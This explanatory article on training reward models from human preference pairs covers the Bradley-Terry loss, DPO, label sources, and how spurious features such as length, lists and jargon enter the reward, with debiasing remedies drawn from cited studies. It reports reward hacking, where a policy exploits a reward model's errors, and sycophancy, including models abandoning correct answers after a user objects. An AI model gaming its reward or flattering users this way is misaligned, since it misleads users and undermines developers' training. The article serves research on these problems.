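# Data augmentation and debiasing of human preference data for reward models

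## How do human comparisons become a reward, and where can the data be changed?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of the models' responses. Developers use it for qualities that are hard to state as a rule, such as helpfulness or tone. People compare responses, and a second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict their choices by giving each response a numerical score. Developers then train the language model to produce responses that score well.

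Before training a reward model on human comparisons, developers often drop some comparisons, add artificial ones or rewrite the responses. Some developers correct the model's scores afterwards. Adding artificial examples is called data augmentation. Debiasing means reducing the influence of a *spurious feature*, a property such as length or formatting that predicts people's choices in the data but that the designer believes should not affect the score. These changes can replace part of the training signal from people's choices with one from a rule, another model or the designer's idea of bias. The size of that part depends on where in the process developers make the change.

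### From a choice to a score

Before RLHF begins, the language model has usually learned to imitate answers written by people. RLHF then uses comparisons because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey for statisticians. Early experiments had people choose among four responses, but later work settled on two, according to *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023). The resulting data consists of *preference pairs*, each a prompt with two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected.

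One example in the survey comes from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. The prompt asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, added that political positions can change, and recommended checking recent sources. The person chose GPT-4's answer. Such a label is a judgement and can be wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists time pressure, cultural context and ambiguity among the influences on it, and notes that a labeller may reward an incorrect answer for sounding confident.

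To build the reward model, developers usually take a pretrained language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. The model reads the prompt $x$ with one response $y$ and returns a score $r(x,y)$. The *Bradley-Terry model*, a statistical rule from 1952, connects two such scores to a choice. It sets the probability of preferring one response to the logistic function of the difference between the scores:

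$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. Training adjusts the reward model to make the following loss as small as possible on average over all pairs:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model currently gives the Ramaphosa answer 1.2 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The difference is 0.7, so the model predicts the person's choice, the Ramaphosa answer, with a probability of about 0.67, and the loss is 0.40. If the person had chosen the Zuma answer, the same scores would give a probability of 0.33 and a loss of 1.10. Each training step pushes the gap in the direction of the recorded choice. The strength of the push equals the probability that the model still assigns to the opposite choice, which is 0.33 in the first case and 0.67 in the second.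 For a correctly ordered pair with a gap of 3, it is only 0.05. Pairs that the model gets wrong therefore have the strongest effect, including pairs with a mistaken label.

The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so adding 100 to both, or any other amount that depends only on the prompt, leaves it unchanged. A score of 1.2 therefore means nothing by itself, and the data give no basis for comparing it with a score on another prompt. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, therefore recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on unseen pairs, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to, rather than reading its raw scores as amounts of value. The formula also uses one score function for everybody, although annotators differ in expertise, attention and values. Liu, Shi and Sun warn that ignoring these differences can bias the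 estimate.

The same arithmetic explains how a spurious feature gets into the reward. If the score is a weighted sum of features of the text, training amounts to logistic regression on the differences between the two responses' features. Features that the responses share cancel out, but any feature that differs can gain weight, even if it had nothing to do with the choice. Unlike its rival, GPT-4's answer had the right name, but it also ran to more than thirty words, used full sentences, hedged and gave advice. Each of these differences explains the choice equally well, because the pair records what the person chose but not why. Separating the explanations requires other pairs, in which the right name comes without the length or the length without the right name.

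If such pairs are scarce, a reward model can predict preferences accurately by relying on a spurious feature. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a dataset in which the longer response was chosen in 80% of pairs. A reward model can reach 80% accuracy on it by counting tokens, the word pieces that language models process. The paper also shows that when quality and a spurious feature are perfectly correlated, a model that rewards the feature and a model that ignores it can make identical predictions. No amount of further data of the same kind would show which of the two a developer has trained. Real data are less extreme, though trained reward models tend to favour long responses.

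### From a score to a trained model

The language model that trains against the reward model is the *policy*, written $\pi$. It generates responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring responses more probable. The usual objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

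The second term penalizes the policy for moving its distribution of responses away from that of a reference model, normally the policy's own starting point, and $\tau$ sets the size of the penalty. Developers include it because a policy optimized strongly for a high score can find responses that exploit the reward model's errors, which researchers call reward hacking.

Another way to use the scores, *best-of-N* sampling, takes less compute because it needs no further training of the language model. The developer draws N responses to a prompt and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. This relies only on the order of scores within one prompt, which the comparisons can support.

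*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Its derivation starts from the objective above, whose optimum has a known form: the best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by $\exp(r(x,y)/\tau)$ and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \tau \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \tau \log Z(x)$$

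where $\pi^*$ is that best policy and $Z(x)$ is the rescaling constant. The constant depends on the prompt alone, so it drops out of the difference between two responses. Putting the rest into the Bradley-Terry loss leaves an expression in the policy's own probabilities:

$$-\log \sigma\left(\tau \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \tau \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

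Changing the pairs therefore affects DPO much as it affects a reward model, and DPO can learn the same spurious features. Developers also combine the two by training a reward model on human pairs, using it to choose between newly generated responses, and running DPO on the resulting pairs. The policy then never trains directly on human choices.

To compare finished models, researchers often report a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's response to another's. The judge is often a language model and may itself favour longer answers. The *length-controlled win rate* is therefore statistically adjusted for response length. AlpacaEval 2, the benchmark that popularised it, fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts with length as one of the variables, then reports a win rate with the estimated effect of length removed.

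### Five places to intervene

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a study of response length in RLHF, maps seven points where a developer can act, from selecting preference pairs to setting the strength of the penalty on the policy's drift. Some of these concern only policy training. The interventions on the data and the score fall into five groups, ordered roughly from closest to the original judgement to farthest from it.

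The developer can change which pairs count, and how much, by dropping, balancing or reweighting them, while leaving the remaining labels as they are. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a dataset paper, describes excluding pairs on which the annotators' average preference was close to zero, because such pairs might add noise. Weighting can also use how strongly annotators prefer one response. For its Llama 2 models, Meta had people mark their preference on four levels and, as *Decoding Alignment* (2025) recounts, added a margin to the loss so that clearer preferences would produce larger score gaps. Subtracting a margin of 1 from the score difference in the example above raises the loss from 0.40 to 0.85, and training pushes the two scores further apart.

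A developer can also leave every text as it is and change which responses are paired, so that an answer to one prompt is set against an answer written for another. Nobody compared those two texts, so the pair needs a *rule-assigned label*, which comes from a rule the designer chose. Liu, Xiong and colleagues label the response that belongs to the prompt as the better one. If neither belongs to it, they record a *tie*, meaning that the two count as equally good. Although no person supplied these labels, few people would dispute most of them, which is why re-pairing comes this early in the order.

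The developer can also paraphrase or shorten a response and keep the original preference label. The person chose between the original texts, so the label applies to the new version only if the edit didn't change whatever they cared about.

Both the text and the label can be new. *When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes Code-Preference-Pairs, a public dataset of more than 55,000 pairs made by inserting bugs into working programs and labeling the broken versions as rejected. A bug is an uncontroversial reason to reject a program, but a rule for labeling style edits depends more on the designer's opinion. Researchers build *counterfactual pairs*, two versions of a response that are meant to differ in only one feature. If they label an answer with bold type and the same answer without it as a tie, they have decided that bold type should not affect the reward.

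The change farthest from the human judgement is a correction to the score itself. The developer leaves the comparison pairs unchanged, trains the reward model as usual, and then subtracts an amount from its score for length or some other feature. A formula determines how much to subtract. If the subtraction reverses the order of two responses, no person compares them.

### Who or what supplied the labels

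Public datasets, including some that researchers describe as human, often do not start with the human judgement that this ordering assumes. *VPO* (2024), a paper on using vote counts in preference training, describes the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) and UltraFeedback as human preference datasets, but UltraFeedback's scores come from GPT-4. SHP's labels come from votes on Reddit comments. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) explains that a comment counts as preferred only if it has more votes than the other and has not been visible for longer. People cast these votes, but a voter may not have read both comments.

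| Dataset | Size | What decides the label | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT comparisons | 19,600 pairs | Human annotators | Singhal and colleagues |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 86,000 pairs | Crowdworkers | *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* |
| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 prompts | Human ratings, averaged and then turned into pairs | Djuhera and colleagues |
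| StackExchange answers | 100,000 pairs used | Upvotes | Singhal and colleagues |
| UltraFeedback | over 60,000 prompts | GPT-4 scores | Djuhera and colleagues |
| RLCD | 40,000 pairs used | Whether the instruction to the generating model asked for a good or a bad answer | Singhal and colleagues |

Developers also mix these sources. Meta trained Llama 2's reward models on its own human comparisons and on public datasets that included SHP and StackExchange data. An early method of training on AI feedback combined human labels for helpfulness with a language model's labels for harmlessness, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025).

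Djuhera and colleagues checked the labels in five public datasets by scoring both responses in each pair with an independent reward model. In four of the five, the chosen response scored higher in only 70% to 80% of pairs. The remaining labels are not necessarily wrong, because the reward model also learned from preference data and makes its own errors. But some labels do look arbitrary, such as those in UltraFeedback for pairs in which GPT-4 had given both responses the same score.

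In the largest documented mixture, people helped label only a small share of the data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collected 40 million public pairs and trained their main reward models on 26 million of them. Fewer than a million pairs went through the stage in which people checked some labels and guided the language models that produced the others. Outside that stage, reward models and language models selected which pairs to keep and which to relabel, without human involvement. The team also trained one experimental version on discarded pairs with the chosen and rejected responses swapped.

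The team then measured how often different labellers reproduced its human-verified labels. Language models alone matched 75% of them on objective questions and 63% on subjective ones. With human guidance and similar human-labelled examples in the prompt, they matched 93% and 84%. People working without AI tools matched 81% and 76%. But the annotators who made the verified labels could consult search engines and language models, and they followed guidelines for each pair that language models had drafted and people had edited. The comparison therefore favours labellers that work in a similar way. The team also acknowledges that its protocol may not fully capture minority preferences.

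## Where do a reward model's biases come from?

A reward model can come to favour long answers in three ways. People may like long answers. The collected pairs may contain more long chosen responses than long rejected ones for some other reason, for example because the more capable of two models also writes more. And training can turn a slight preference for length in the pairs into a strong one in the scores. Correcting for length brings the reward closer to people's judgement when it removes an artefact of data collection, but if people do like long answers, it replaces their judgement with the designer's.

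Ordinary preference pairs rarely separate taste from artefact, so measuring taste takes counterfactual pairs.

### What people like when one feature changes

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built such pairs for five features common in language models' writing: length, structure (bulleted or numbered lists), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with the user's view or framing) and vagueness (many general statements in place of a few specific ones). They used 100 queries for each feature. The queries for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two models' answers. The team generated the sycophancy queries, which express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?", and for vagueness it used questions about research on language processing.

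GPT-4o answered each query, rewrote the answer to add the feature, and then rewrote that version to remove it. The comparison uses only the two rewrites, so that both texts have been through rewriting, which can itself change tone or polish. In the paper's example for jargon, a plain sentence about healthy blood pressure becomes one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". In the appendix, the instruction for removing structure is to remove agreeable language, with no mention of lists. The same text appears under sycophancy, so this is probably a copying error, but if the team used it, the structure pairs isolate their feature less well than the others.

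Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Crowdworkers in the United States and the United Kingdom judged the pairs for four of the five features. The researchers judged the pairs for vagueness themselves, because the questions needed expertise. They already regarded vagueness as a flaw, so this is the least independent of the five results.

The team then scored the same pairs with four public reward models, all trained on an 80,000-pair collection called Skywork.

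| Feature | How often people preferred the version with more of it | How often the reward models did |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | About as often as the models | 89.5% |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Vagueness | Much less often than the models | About 61% |
| Sycophancy | About 50% | Slightly less often than people |

The reward models' preference for lists seems to reflect a real human preference. People chose the list about as often as the models did, and the two disagreed on only 12.6% of pairs. Training this preference out of the models would make them agree less with the people in the study. In the comparisons of length and jargon, however, people mostly preferred the shorter or plainer version, while the reward models chose the longer or more technical one about twice as often as people did.

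The sycophancy result is harder to interpret because the reward models chose the agreeable version about as often as people did overall, but disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of individual pairs. Two independent coin flips would disagree 50% of the time. So the models often failed to predict when people would prefer the agreeable version.

The human judgements are noisy. After the team dropped ties and three-way splits, 89 length pairs remained, and the reported agreement rate implies that all three judges agreed on only 14 of them. With so few pairs, the human figure of 33.7% could be off by about ten points either way, but it would still be far below the models' 60.1%.

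Bharadwaj and colleagues also calculated how strongly a difference in each feature correlated with winning the comparison. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was -0.12 for the human labels and +0.36 for a reward model's. The paper describes the features as nearly three times more predictive of the model's preferences than of people's, but this compares only the sizes of the correlations. The change of sign is arguably more important, since it means that people on average mildly disliked the features the model rewarded.

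Much larger sets of ordinary human comparisons also provide evidence on agreement with the user. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) starts from the point that agreeing is often correct. It used a language model to grade how far each response endorsed what the user had said, on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. In Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. In all three, the most common outcome was that both responses agreed with the user to the same degree.

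Part of this gap is expected, because good answers should agree with valid claims. On valid factual claims, the gap was 14.5 points in Anthropic's data and 14.2 in Chatbot Arena. But Chatbot Arena's voters also favoured agreement with invalid moral or interpersonal claims, by 23.4 points. On such claims the gap was only 3.4 points in Anthropic's data, and it was -2.3 in Community Alignment, where annotators slightly preferred the response that pushed back. The gap also varied with the stakes of the claim, but in no consistent direction. As the stakes rose from low to high, it grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena and shrank from 12.5 to 2.9 in Anthropic's data.

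These differences may reflect the role in which people made their choices. Anthropic asked crowdworkers to pick the more helpful response as if they had written the request. Chatbot Arena's voters are real users judging for themselves, and Community Alignment was designed to sample diverse values. The preferences a developer measures therefore depend on whom they ask and how. The gaps also reflect more than taste, since two different models usually wrote the competing answers in Chatbot Arena, and the more agreeable model may have been better in other ways.

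When a language model supplies the labels, its biases enter the data. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges and found that they preferred the sycophantic version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people preferred it in about half. A judge's instructions can add to the effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model using judges whose grading criteria stressed values such as supportiveness or social harmony. The resulting model endorsed things it should have challenged about 3 percentage points more often than one trained with criteria that played down the same values. The team had selected these values because they seemed likely to favour sycophancy, and values picked at random moved the result in both directions.

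### How a lean gets into the pairs

In the controlled test, people rejected the response with jargon in about four out of five pairs, but the reward models' training data slightly favored jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 training pairs and found that when only one response used jargon, that response was chosen 54.4% of the time. For lists, the figure was 65.5%. A plausible reason for the reversal on jargon is that technical terms in ordinary answers come with things people do want, such as accuracy, while the rewritten pairs in the controlled test kept everything but the terms roughly constant.

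*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger et al., 2026) shows how such a lean gives a feature weight in the reward model's score. The paper analyses DPO for a policy whose preferences between responses depend on a weighted sum of features. Under this assumption, DPO reduces to the same logistic regression as training a reward model whose score is a weighted sum of features.

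Write $\Delta\phi$ for the chosen response's features minus the rejected response's, $\mu$ for the average of $\Delta\phi$ over all pairs, and $\Sigma$ for the average of $\Delta\phi\,\Delta\phi^\top$, the second-moment matrix. The diagonal of $\Sigma$ records how much the two responses differ in each feature. The other entries, the cross-moments, record whether two features tend to differ in the same direction. The constant $\beta$ is the strength of DPO's penalty, written $\tau$ above, and equals 1 for a plain reward model. As long as the score gaps are small, a straight line approximates the logistic function well, $\sigma(z) \approx \tfrac12 + \tfrac{z}{4}$, and the average gradient of the loss becomes

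$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mu + \frac{\beta^2}{4}\,\Sigma\,\theta$$

where $\theta$ holds the learned weights, measured from those of the reference model. At the start $\theta$ is zero and only the first term counts, so any feature that is more common in chosen responses gains weight from the first step. As the weights grow, the second term pushes back and takes the overlap between features into account. Training settles where the two balance:

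$$\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\Sigma^{-1}\mu$$

A spurious feature can get weight from this formula in two ways. The first, which the paper calls mean bias, occurs when the feature is more common in chosen responses than in rejected ones, so its entry in $\mu$ is not zero. The second is leakage, which occurs when the feature tends to differ between the two responses along with a feature that people care about. The regression then divides the credit between the two features, which can give the spurious one weight even if it is equally common in chosen and rejected responses.

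Take one true feature and one spurious feature, each with a variance of 1 (strictly, a second moment of 1), and a cross-moment of 0.4. Let the true feature be higher in chosen responses by 0.05 on average and the spurious one by 0.03. With $\beta = 1$, the formula gives

$$\theta_{\text{true}} = \frac{2\,(0.05 - 0.4\times 0.03)}{1-0.4^2} \approx 0.090, \qquad \theta_{\text{spurious}} = \frac{2\,(0.03 - 0.4\times 0.05)}{1-0.4^2} \approx 0.024$$

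The spurious feature ends up with about a quarter of the true feature's weight. Mean bias contributes about +0.071 to its weight and leakage about -0.048. Leakage works against the bias here because 0.02 of the feature's 0.03 mean bias is what one would expect from a feature that accompanies the true one. If the spurious feature had been equally common in chosen and rejected responses, only the -0.048 would remain, and the model would penalise the feature.

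If the average difference is exactly 0.02, the two channels cancel and the spurious weight is zero. This is the normal result when people choose by the true feature alone, in line with the Bradley-Terry model, and the learner has access to that feature, although Moya and colleagues treat it as a coincidence that almost never happens. The spurious feature is then more common in chosen responses only because it is correlated with the true one, so the regression assigns it no weight. In this simple setting, a lasting spurious weight therefore points to a preference for the feature itself, a collection process that ties it to the label, or a quality that people value and the learner can't measure directly.

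More data of the same kind does not remove the spurious feature's weight, because the weight depends only on the averages $\mu$ and $\Sigma$. A larger sample estimates those averages more precisely, so the learned weight converges on 0.024, not zero. Moya and colleagues therefore split the error in later use into a part that shrinks as the number of pairs grows and a part that remains. The remaining part does harm only when the feature's relation to quality changes. If the spurious feature in the example became more common in the worse responses, and its average difference went from +0.03 to -0.03, the average score gap between better and worse responses would fall by about 27%.

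The derivation covers weighted-sum scores and small gaps, but simulations show a similar pattern beyond these limits. A neural network that had to learn the features itself ranked only about 25% of pairs correctly once the team reversed the spurious relation, and more training data did not help. The team also trained a language model with DPO to choose between invented hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while lobby size, building age and similar details were only correlated with quality in the training set. Accuracy was 92% when this correlation held, 74% when it was absent and 64% when it was reversed. In all these tests, the designers knew which features were spurious because they had designed them that way. The theory also assumes that changing a spurious feature does not change people's preferences, which was evidently not true of lists in the experiment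 by Bharadwaj and colleagues.

Agreement with the user and correctness are a realistic example of correlated features. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that when the users' claims in a dataset are valid, rewarding agreement with them is right, but the reward model can still learn to reward agreement more generally.

A bias can also arise because different models wrote the two responses in a preference pair. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, traced such a case in OLMo 3, an open model with published training data and intermediate versions. When a version answered a multiple-choice question correctly, they objected with one of eleven replies, such as "Are you sure?", and counted how often it switched to a wrong answer. The 7-billion-parameter model switched in 12% of cases after learning to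 imitate example answers, and in 32% after DPO.

The DPO data contained no human choices. In 125,000 pairs, a rule labeled the response by Qwen3-32B as chosen and the one by the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B as rejected. In another 125,000, GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of 23 models. The rule-labeled pairs caused most of the change. Training on them alone produced more switching than training on the full dataset, while training on GPT-4.1's choices alone produced less than half of the increase.

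Yet the pairs don't appear to favor agreeing with the user. Only 4% contain more than one turn of conversation, and the user corrects a fact in just 11 pairs. In none of those 11 does the model give in to a wrong objection. Overall, a language-model judge found agreement with the user in 5.9% of the chosen responses and 6.4% of the rejected ones. When exactly one of the two responses endorsed a user's false premise, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time.

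The explanation offered by Blank and colleagues turns on what a label of this kind measures. Let $p_C(y)$ be the probability that the model behind the chosen responses writes the text $y$, and $p_R(y)$ the same for the model behind the rejected ones. Given two texts $a$ and $b$, one from each model, the probability that $a$ is the chosen one is

$$\sigma\left(\ln\frac{p_C(a)}{p_R(a)} - \ln\frac{p_C(b)}{p_R(b)}\right)$$

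This is the Bradley-Terry model with the score $\ln\,(p_C(y)/p_R(y))$. The score that best fits the labels therefore measures how much more typical a text is of the large model than of the small one. Better answers raise it because the large model gives more of them, but so does any other habit that is more common in the large model. One such habit was giving in and switching after an objection, which Qwen3-32B did in 13.6% of cases and Qwen3-0.6B in 0.6%.

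In a test with 15 models trained on responses from different pairs of models, the logarithm of the ratio between the paired models' switching rates accounted for 76% of the variation in the results. The trained model switched in 35% of cases with the original Qwen labels and in 0.6% with the labels reversed. Reversing the labels did not solve the problem, because it also rewarded the small model's weaker answers. Accuracy on the full set of test questions fell from 56% to 39%, partly because many outputs no longer contained a readable answer.

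Filtering the data didn't reduce the switching either. The team ranked the pairs by how closely the difference between their two responses matched the internal change that DPO had caused in the model, then removed the top 60,000. With random samples of the data, switching rose gradually from 14% with 10,000 pairs to 31% with 75,000. The tendency seems to come from small effects across the whole dataset, although the paper doesn't establish how answers to unrelated questions contribute to it.

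The finding holds only for objections that name no alternative, a limit that is not visible in the averages. When the user insisted on a particular wrong answer, the OLMo model gave way in 97.5% of cases before DPO and 96.7% after it. The two Qwen models also hardly changed, and the smaller one gave way slightly more often. The study trained no separate reward models, but it found the effect with six other training methods that contrast chosen with rejected responses, and the formula above applies to a reward model as much as to DPO.

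Ranking responses by which model wrote them is therefore riskier than it looks, even if the larger model's answers are better. Mixing responses from many models may be safer. The published version of Tülu 3, another open model, was trained on language-model judgements of responses by many models, and its switching rate fell from 11% to 7% during DPO. When Blank and colleagues replaced those responses with the two Qwen models' answers to the same prompts, the switching rate rose to 27%.

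### What training adds

The best-known comparison of bias in preference data with bias in reward is a 2023 study by Singhal and colleagues. They checked how often the longer response was chosen in three datasets, trained reward models on those datasets, and measured how strongly reward correlated with length among eight responses to the same prompt. They used Llama-7B, which is now several generations old, so the exact figures are out of date.

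| Dataset | Source of the labels | Longer response chosen | Reward model's accuracy | Correlation of reward with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Annotators | 55.7% | 61.5% | 0.72 |
| StackExchange | Upvotes | 59.6% | 70% | 0.55 |
| RLCD | Instruction to the generating model | 63.1% | 80% | 0.67 |

The table's columns measure different things, so they do not prove that training magnified a small bias many times over. A label is one noisy choice, whereas a reward estimates whatever makes choices predictable. If length were the only predictable influence on the WebGPT choices, a perfectly fitted reward model would follow length almost exactly, even though the longer answer won only 55.7% of the time. The actual model was right in 61.5% of cases, about six points more than always picking the longer answer would achieve. The high correlation shows that the model had learned little besides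 length, but does not by itself show that it overestimated how much length mattered to the annotators.

Individual pairs give better evidence of overreliance on length. Singhal and colleagues tracked the score gap for each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs it stayed near zero, so the model had learned little from them. The model's confident correct predictions usually favored the longer response, and its confident errors almost always did. The team suspects that a few easy pairs, in which length predicts the label, disproportionately affect training. Balancing the data by length does not always remove the bias. When the team balanced the RLCD pairs, the correlation with length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62.

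The bias then passes to the policy. On WebGPT prompts, reinforcement learning raised the average response length from 100 to 230 tokens. To measure how much of the reward gain came from length, researchers grouped responses into 20-token bands and compared the policy's rewards before and after training within each band. Improvement among responses of similar length accounted for 2% of the gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on StackExchange.

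The team also replaced the reward model with a formula that looks only at length:

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

The reward is highest at a target length $L$, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for StackExchange and 120 for RLCD. Simulated annotators built from commercial language models compared the trained policies with the model that training started from. Policies trained with the formula won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on StackExchange and 64% on RLCD, while those trained with a real reward model won 58%, 58% and 63%. By this measure, the formula, which contains no human judgement, did about as well as a reward model trained on preference pairs.

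The judges' preference for longer responses explains only part of this. Choosing the longest of eight responses from the starting model gave win rates of only 48%, 57% and 52%, even though on WebGPT and RLCD those responses were longer than the ones from the policies trained with the formula. Training for length must therefore have changed something else. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the reference model prevented repetitive padding and forced the policy to fill the extra space with description. This fits with the drop in win rates on WebGPT and RLCD, to 53% and 51%, when the penalty was removed.

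Training data in which an irrelevant pattern is common does not always make a model less accurate. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted irrelevant patterns in 10% or 90% of the training data, such as a needless date in the correct answers. They trained Llama models of three sizes by imitation, by DPO and by KTO, a related preference method. Moving from 10% to 90% often lowered accuracy, most clearly in a question-answering task where the planted pattern was to give no answer. In arithmetic, however, accuracy with DPO and KTO stayed about the same or improved slightly. The study trained no reward models, and it measured only whether the answers were right, so a model could have added the planted pattern to every solution and still scored well.

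## What happens when pairs are dropped, balanced or reweighted?

A developer who wants to weaken a bias in the data can leave every text and label as it was and change only how much each pair counts. Let $d_i$ be the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score in pair $i$, and let $\omega_i$ be the weight of that pair. The reward model then minimises

$$\frac{\sum_i \omega_i\,\big[-\log\sigma(d_i)\big]}{\sum_i \omega_i}$$

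Reweighting multiplies each preference pair's loss by a weight. Equal weights give the ordinary loss, a weight of zero drops the pair, and a weight of 2 works like a second copy of it. Unequal weights give some labellers less influence than others, and which labellers lose influence depends on the rule or model used to set the weights.

Suppose the longer response wins 60 of 100 pairs. A reward model trained only on which response is longer would learn a reward gap of $\ln(60/40) \approx 0.41$ in favour of the longer one, which corresponds to a 60% probability that it wins. A developer can reduce this gap to zero by randomly discarding 20 of the 60 pairs that the longer response won, which leaves 40 wins on each side. Giving each of those 60 pairs a weight of two thirds has the same effect but keeps all 100 pairs, because each side then has a total weight of 40.

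Discarding 20 pairs removes whatever else the model could have learned from their prompts and texts, and the result depends on which 20 are discarded. Weighting keeps all the pairs. A standard measure of effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. It gives 80 pairs for discarding and 96 for weighting.

In both cases, the people who chose the longer response lose a third of their influence, whatever their reason. If 15 of them chose it because only the longer response was correct, their choices count as 10. The people who chose the shorter response keep their full influence, even if they didn't read to the end of the longer one.

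### Balancing by length

Singhal and colleagues balanced their three datasets by length by discarding pairs. They sorted the pairs into ten-token bins by the difference in length between the chosen and rejected responses, then discarded pairs from the larger bins until, for example, the chosen response was 20 tokens longer as often as it was 20 tokens shorter. This removes at least 11% of the pairs in WebGPT, 19% in StackExchange and 26% in RLCD, because the longer response was chosen in that many more pairs than the shorter one.

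The team also tried selecting pairs by the model's confidence. It trained a reward model for several passes, averaged each pair's score gap over those passes, and trained a new model on about half of the data, mainly low-confidence pairs. Another remedy, random re-pairing, adds pairs by matching a response that lost its original comparison with a response to a different prompt and marking the losing response as chosen. There are a quarter as many added pairs as original ones, and their labels are assigned by this rule.

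The table gives each reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs, followed by the correlation between its reward and response length.

| Training pairs | WebGPT | StackExchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, unchanged | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, -0.13 | 61.9%, -0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Selected by confidence | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |
| With random re-pairing | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

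On WebGPT, balancing removed the reward model's preference for length, but accuracy fell to 52.6%, which is close to guessing, so the model had learned little else from the balanced pairs. Part of the drop comes from the test, since the held-out pairs still favour longer responses and a model that ignores length is less accurate on them. On StackExchange, the model still reached 61.9% with almost no correlation with length, which shows that a reward model can learn other things from balanced data. On RLCD, the correlation with length hardly changed, perhaps because of the few easy pairs mentioned earlier.

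Balancing may have caused the slightly negative correlations on WebGPT and StackExchange. Moya and colleagues calculated that leakage alone produces a negative weight on length under the condition that balancing creates. If longer answers are better on average, perfect balance makes the reward model penalise length, although nobody expressed such a preference.

The team then trained policies with these reward models. The next table shows each policy's average response length in tokens and how often simulated annotators preferred it to a policy trained with the unchanged reward model.

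| Training pairs | WebGPT | StackExchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, unchanged | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Balanced by length | Not reported | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| Selected by confidence | 141, 44% | 244, 44% | 97, 50% |
| With random re-pairing | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |

No remedy worked on all three datasets. Balancing worked well on StackExchange, where responses became even shorter than those of the starting model, at 203 tokens, and the judges preferred them. A lower correlation in the reward model did not reliably produce shorter responses. On RLCD, re-pairing reduced the correlation from 0.67 to 0.43, yet the policy's responses grew from 94 to 112 tokens.

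Changes to policy training were no more dependable. Singhal and colleagues tried tripling the penalty for moving away from the reference model, rescaling the rewards, subtracting a length penalty from the score, and leaving long responses out of training. Several of these changes shortened responses considerably; on WebGPT, the length fell from 230 tokens to between 120 and 128. But the policies still wrote longer responses than the starting model, and none beat the ordinary policy in the simulated comparisons. Subtracting a length penalty and leaving out long responses each prevented successful training on two of the three datasets.

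### Deleting every pair with a given format

Length balancing works because every response has a length, and the preferred response is longer in many pairs and shorter in many others. Bold type and lists are less evenly spread, so a developer might prefer to delete every pair that contains them. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) tested this on UltraFeedback, deleting 57% of 71,600 pairs because at least one response contained bold type or a list.

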